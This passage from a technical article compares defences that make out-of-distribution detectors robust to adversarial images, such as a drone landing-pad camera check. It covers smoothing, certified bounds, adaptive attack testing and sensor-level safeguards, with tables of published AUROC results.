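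Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested several methods under the same conditions, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a budget of 8/255. The table shows the AUROC, averaged here over their six sets of OOD images. Outlier exposure uses unaltered outliers, while TRADES, a form of adversarial training for classifiers, uses none.

| Method | Altered in training | No attack | Normal altered | OOD altered | Both altered |
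|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | Nothing | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| ATOM | Outliers | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| TRADES | Normal images | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| ALOE | Both | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| ATD | Both | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| HALO | Both | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

HALO is clearly the best of these under attack, though its ordinary AUROC is about 0.06 lower than that of outlier exposure. TRADES did slightly better than ALOE under every attack, even though it was trained without outliers. The two-dimensional example therefore probably overstates how much protection depends on altering both kinds of image.

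ATD did much worse here than in its own paper, partly because Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained its classifier without the extra images used in the original. With extra images for both methods, ATD scored 0.59 with both sets altered and HALO scored 0.61. Handwritten digits also greatly raised ATD's average in the main test. With both sets altered, it scored 0.95 on the digits and between 0.35 and 0.46 on the other five OOD sets.

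The results get worse with more varied normal images. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, no method in the HALO study had an AUROC above 0.5 when both sets were altered. Images of one landing pad are in some ways less varied than images of 100 categories of object, but they also have to cover rain, dusk and glare, so it's hard to guess how well the methods would work on them.

### The missing outliers

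Most of these methods need outliers for training, and in-domain collection supplies only normal images. Food photographs are easy to find for use as outliers, but they do little to help a detector recognise a thin smear on the lens. Azizmalayeri and colleagues note that ALOE's use of outliers works only if the outliers are close to the OOD images that later appear.

A team could stage faults with tape, grease and unfamiliar objects, or add artificial damage to its normal images. It would have to keep these images out of its locked test set of known faults, or the test would only show that the detector recognises what it was trained on. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Mirzaei and colleagues that uses image-text models to supplement the outliers. Such a model might produce an image of a landing pad seen through a dirty lens, with the usual risk that the detector learns the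 generator's artifacts.

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, avoid the problem by training only on normal images and altered versions of them. Adversarial training tends to produce network weights where a small change sharply raises the loss. Their method, SaGD, searches for weights where the loss stays low after small changes. The anomaly score is the distance from an image's feature vector to one of its nearest neighbours in the training data. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the AUROC averaged 0.948 over one test without an attack and five with attacks at 8/255.

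This can't be compared with HALO's much lower 0.62, because the attacks on SaGD came from a standard toolbox for misleading classifiers, and the paper describes none aimed at the distance score. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, SaGD's AUROC was 0.873 without an attack and higher under all but one of the five attacks, reaching 0.881 under PGD. An attacker targeting the detector could always leave the image unchanged, so such an attack should never raise the AUROC. These attacks evidently had little to do with the anomaly score, and SaGD's resistance to a direct attack remains unknown.

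### Scoring noisy copies

Smoothing needs no retraining. The detector makes several copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, scores them all and takes the median. The noise may disrupt the precise pattern of changes that an attack depends on. Suppose an attacked image scores 2, and five noisy copies score 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11. The median is 9, so a detector that raises an alarm above 5 now catches the image.

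ROSS, the 2026 method by Stoica and colleagues, also uses the spread of these scores, because they found that the scores of OOD images tend to vary more under noise. It measures the spread by the median distance from the median. In the example, the distances are 7, 6, 0, 1 and 2, so the spread is 2. Let m be the median score, d the spread, and t₀ the value that 95% of normal images stay below. With the sign reversed so that higher means stranger, the final score is:

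s(x) = m if m ≥ t₀

s(x) = m − λ(t₀ − m)/d if m < t₀

The second line gives a bonus to images that already look normal and have stable scores, but the bonus never moves an image across t₀. With a threshold at t₀ or higher, which flags at most about 5% of normal images, ROSS therefore raises exactly the same alarms as median smoothing alone. A camera needs a false-alarm rate this low. Stoica and colleagues report a lower average FPR95 for ROSS than for the median on unaltered images (46% compared with 54%), but the formula allows this only if the threshold in that test was below t₀.

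The amount of noise determines how much ordinary detection performance the method loses. The table shows the AUROC on CIFAR-10 for ROSS with the GEN score. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise of 0.1 is about 25 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Noise | No attack | OOD altered, 4/255 | OOD altered, 8/255 | Normal altered, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
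| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The best version, which scores images by their estimated distance from the classifier's decision boundaries, reached 0.59 at 8/255 in both directions. Without smoothing, the same score fell to 0.18 when the OOD images were altered. Smoothing helped, but 82% of the altered OOD images still passed at the usual 95% threshold. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, every version stayed below 0.45.

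Even these figures may be too high, because the attacks behind them target the plain score and ignore the smoothing. An appendix describes an attack that targets the complete method by averaging the gradient over random noise. It left the AUROC about 3 points higher than the attack on the plain score did. Stoica and colleagues argue that at such low noise the plain gradient gives a more precise direction. But they ran this attack only at 4/255 and with five noisy copies instead of the usual 25. An adversary who knows the whole detector can still choose the attack on the plain score, so a well-designed attack on the complete method should do at least as well. One that does worse probably hasn't found the weakest point. The 0.59 therefore reflects only the attacks tried so far, and a better attack could lower it.

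Processing extra copies adds little computing time for small pictures. With 25 copies, the time per CIFAR picture rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds, because the graphics card processed the copies together. A network that already keeps the card busy with one full-size frame would need closer to 25 times as long. The strongest network in Keser and colleagues' driving tests ran at 16 frames per second, so with 25 copies it could drop below one frame per second.

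### What smoothing can prove

Smoothing also comes with a mathematical guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved a tight one for classifiers, which holds for networks of any size or design. Chiang and colleagues applied median smoothing to object detectors in 2020. For the median score, the guarantee works as follows. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let r be the length of the adversary's change, meaning the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. The true median after the change must lie between two percentiles of the noisy scores before it:

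from Φ(−r/σ) to Φ(r/σ)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If r equals σ, the new median lies between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the old scores. If both percentiles are below the threshold, or both are above it, no change of that length can alter the decision.

The problem is that r grows with the number of pixels. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies only this kind of overall length, which is a different limit from a per-pixel budget.

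| Image | Length of a full 8/255 change | Multiple of σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR picture, 3,072 values | 1.7 | 17 |
| Landing-pad frame, 3,686,400 values | 60 | 600 |

At 17 standard deviations, the two percentiles are practically 0 and 100, so the guarantee is of no use. With σ = 0.1, a change of length σ on a CIFAR picture amounts to less than half a step per pixel value. More noise would extend the guarantee to larger changes, but noise of 0.25 ruined ordinary detection in the ROSS tests.

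Estimating extreme percentiles also takes many noisy copies. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls slow prediction and certification the main weakness of the approach. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) combines smoothing with a diffusion model that removes noise. This combination may allow more noise for the same loss of detail, but it requires running another large network.

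Another option is to limit how much the network's output can change. If a network is *1-Lipschitz*, its output changes by at most the length of the change to the image. An image whose score is 0.5 above the threshold therefore needs a change of length at least 0.5 to pass. Béthune and colleagues used such networks in 2023 for one-class classification, which defines a single class of normal images and so suits in-domain data. The guarantee has the same problem with image size, because changing every pixel value in a landing-pad frame by 8/255 produces a change of length 60.

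### Proven limits for a per-pixel budget

*Interval bound propagation* replaces each pixel value with the range allowed by a per-pixel budget and calculates the range that each unit of the network can produce. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b, where a is between 0.49 and 0.51 and b is between 0.19 and 0.21. Its smallest possible value is 2 × 0.49 − 3 × 0.21 = 0.35, and its largest is 2 × 0.51 − 3 × 0.19 = 0.45. The next layer takes this range as its input, and the calculation continues layer by layer to the final score.

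The ranges are always valid but often too wide. If a later unit subtracts this value from a copy of itself, the true result is 0, but the method gives a range from −0.1 to 0.1 because it treats the two as unrelated. The excess width builds up from layer to layer, so the bounds are useful only for fairly shallow networks trained to keep the ranges narrow.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) trained such networks with a method called GOOD in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*. GOOD uses the classifier's confidence to recognise normal images and lowers the proven upper limit on that confidence around each outlier. The outliers were 50 million small web images. Some resembled the normal classes, so Bitterwolf and colleagues also tried applying the limit to only the easiest share of the outliers. The table shows results with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, CIFAR-100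 as the OOD data and a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255). The *guaranteed* AUROC assumes that every OOD image reaches its proven limit, so no attack within the budget can push the real AUROC below this figure.

| Share of outliers with limits | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, strongest attack found | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
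| 100% | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Strengthening the guarantee makes ordinary detection worse. On an easier task, with house numbers as normal and CIFAR-10 pictures as OOD, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.98 at a budget of 0.03, with almost no loss. This is encouraging for a camera at a fixed site, where normal images look much alike, but less so for faults that leave most of the image unchanged.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, found a way to avoid most of the loss. Their method, ProoD, trains a small discriminator with interval bounds and combines it with an ordinary large classifier:

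p(y | x) = p(y | x, normal) p(normal | x) + (1/K)(1 − p(normal | x))

Suppose there are K = 10 classes and a proof that no allowed change to the image can raise the discriminator's p(normal | x) above 0.2. The combined confidence then cannot exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, even if the attack raises the large classifier's confidence to 1.

Meinke and colleagues tested this on Restricted ImageNet, which contains photographs of nine types of animal, again with a budget of 0.01. Accuracy was 97.3%, slightly higher than an ordinary classifier's. The table gives the AUROC.

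| OOD images | ProoD, no attack | ProoD, guaranteed | Discriminator alone, no attack | Discriminator alone, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Aircraft | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Cars | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The discriminator alone is closer to what would be used at a landing pad, since a separate input check has no classes. It is somewhat worse at detecting ordinary outliers but has the strongest guarantee for photographs of this size. However, its outliers were pictures from other ImageNet categories, and a smeared view of the pad differs much less from a normal view than a car does from a dog.

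The proof covers altered OOD images but not altered normal ones, so an adversary could still cause false alarms. Meinke and colleagues also report that no current method, including theirs, gives a useful bound on the false positive rate (the share of OOD images accepted as normal) under attack. An AUROC guarantee doesn't provide one, because if the threshold accepts 95% of normal images and every OOD image scores just within it, the AUROC is about 0.95 but the detector misses every OOD image.

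### How to judge a defence

The minimum test of a defence is an *adaptive attack*, which targets the complete defended detector. OSAD, the defended system mentioned earlier, had an AUROC of 0.81 under an attack on the classifier but 0.54 under a direct attack on the detector. For ATD, the figures were 0.918 and 0.837.

The attack also has to work properly. Lyons Keenan and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps against HALO. When they altered both sets, the AUROC fell from 0.631 with 5 steps to 0.618 with 40, and hardly changed between 40 and 120. This plateau is reassuring but not sufficient to show that the attack works. Bitterwolf and colleagues explain that training can make the score flat around an outlier, so the gradient is zero and the attack cannot make progress, even when there is a weak spot nearby.

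Meinke and colleagues therefore started their attacks from several versions of each image, including one with reduced contrast, and added an attack that needs no gradients. Such changes can greatly affect the results. ACET, another method that alters outliers in training, had an AUROC under attack of 0.745 in the 2020 study and 0.040 in theirs, at the same budget and for the same pair of datasets. They had retrained ACET with a different network and different outliers, which may explain part of the drop, but they report that the original ACET models did even worse.

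The perturbation budget should match what an adversary could do at the site. ALOE's original tests used only 1/255. At 8/255, Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.29 with both sets altered, using the classifier's confidence as the score. A small change to every pixel is the wrong model for a printed object. Masked PGD, a variant described by Lorenz and colleagues, is a better starting point because it confines the changes to one region of the image.

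Testing both directions is standard advice, but papers disagree about whether a detector should raise an alarm on an altered normal image. HALO and SaGD count such an alarm as a mistake, while Meinke and colleagues argue that some alterations make a normal image so untypical that it should count as OOD. Over a landing pad, the answer depends on the monitored model. If someone alters a view of a person so that the model draws no box, the operator needs an alarm. A detector trained to ignore such changes will not raise one. Making the detector robust therefore helps only if the monitored model is robust too, or if the test measures how often an attack both makes the model fail and avoids an alarm, using several weights for these two goals.

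Lorenz and colleagues want every OOD detector tested on standard attacks against the classifier. They include adaptive attacks as the last level of their roadmap, but do not regard defence against them as the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. That is reasonable for a detector meant only to catch fog and dirty lenses, but operators who expect deliberate interference need to go beyond the roadmap's first level.

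### Tests on full-size images

None of these experiments attacked a defended detector on full-size images from a real place of use.

| Defence | Most demanding images tested under attack | Needs outliers | Attack on the complete detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATD | CIFAR-100 | Yes | Yes |
| HALO | TinyImageNet | Yes | Yes |
| SaGD | CIFAR-100 | No | None described |
| ROSS | CIFAR-100 | No | Only at 4/255, with five copies |
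| ProoD | Restricted ImageNet | Yes | Yes, with a proof |

Stoica and colleagues tested ROSS on ImageNet, but only without attacks. Its average AUROC there was 0.842, the same as for the median alone.

A landing-pad frame has 1,200 times as many values as a CIFAR picture, so training and testing take much more computation. Meinke and colleagues considered the computation needed to train ATOM and ACET infeasible even at ImageNet resolution. Shrinking the frame would reduce the computation and give the adversary fewer values to change, but it could hide a thin smear or a distant person.

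A team could still run a small, useful test by attacking its own detector on a few hundred frames from held-back flights, half of them with staged faults, at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. If one or two steps get most of the faults accepted, the detector offers no protection against a digital attack, and the team can plan for that.

### Measures outside the detector

Some protection can come from limiting what an adversary knows and can access. Azizmalayeri and colleagues constructed images to fool other detectors and then tested ATD on them. With both sets altered, ATD's AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.69 under a direct attack. The transferred images came from a simpler, one-step attack, so secrecy accounts for only part of the difference. A detector that uses CLIP or DINO is also hard to keep secret, because anyone can download the network and attack its features directly.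 Only the site's reference images and threshold can then be kept secret.

Authenticating the camera's signal protects only against digital changes. It can't detect a poster on the ground or a film on the lens, because the signal is unaltered in both cases. To guard against these, the operator needs fences, inspections of the pad and a check before each flight that the lens is clean.

A second kind of sensor is harder to deceive with the same trick. A thermal camera over the pad would still show a warm person after someone had altered the ordinary image, and the aircraft could land only if both systems classify the pad as empty. This protects best when the sensors fail for different reasons, but a sheet of insulating material could hide a person from both, and on a hot day the concrete may be about as warm as skin. Requiring both systems to agree can also stop more safe landings. If the ordinary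 system wrongly stops 2% of landings and the thermal one 3%, together they may wrongly stop up to 5%, and an adversary who only wants to block landings can attack either system.

Another defence is to check for consistency over time. As a drone descends from 50 to 20 metres, an object on the pad becomes 2.5 times as wide in the image, and a printed pattern has to keep working at every size. The road posters mentioned earlier worked best at 9 to 10 metres, which suggests that this is difficult, though that experiment did not include a consistency check. An adversary who controls every frame digitally has an easier task. In Kaya and colleagues' experiments, whole batches of altered images had ordinary statistics.

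Movement can expose a replayed recording. Suppose the drone's camera sees a strip 46 metres wide from a height of 40 metres, so each metre of ground covers about 28 pixels. If the drone moves sideways by a small random distance, say 1 metre, the painted lines should shift by about 28 pixels. An old recording will not show that shift at the right moment. An adversary would have to generate a convincing view in real time, which is possible but much harder than replaying a stored video.
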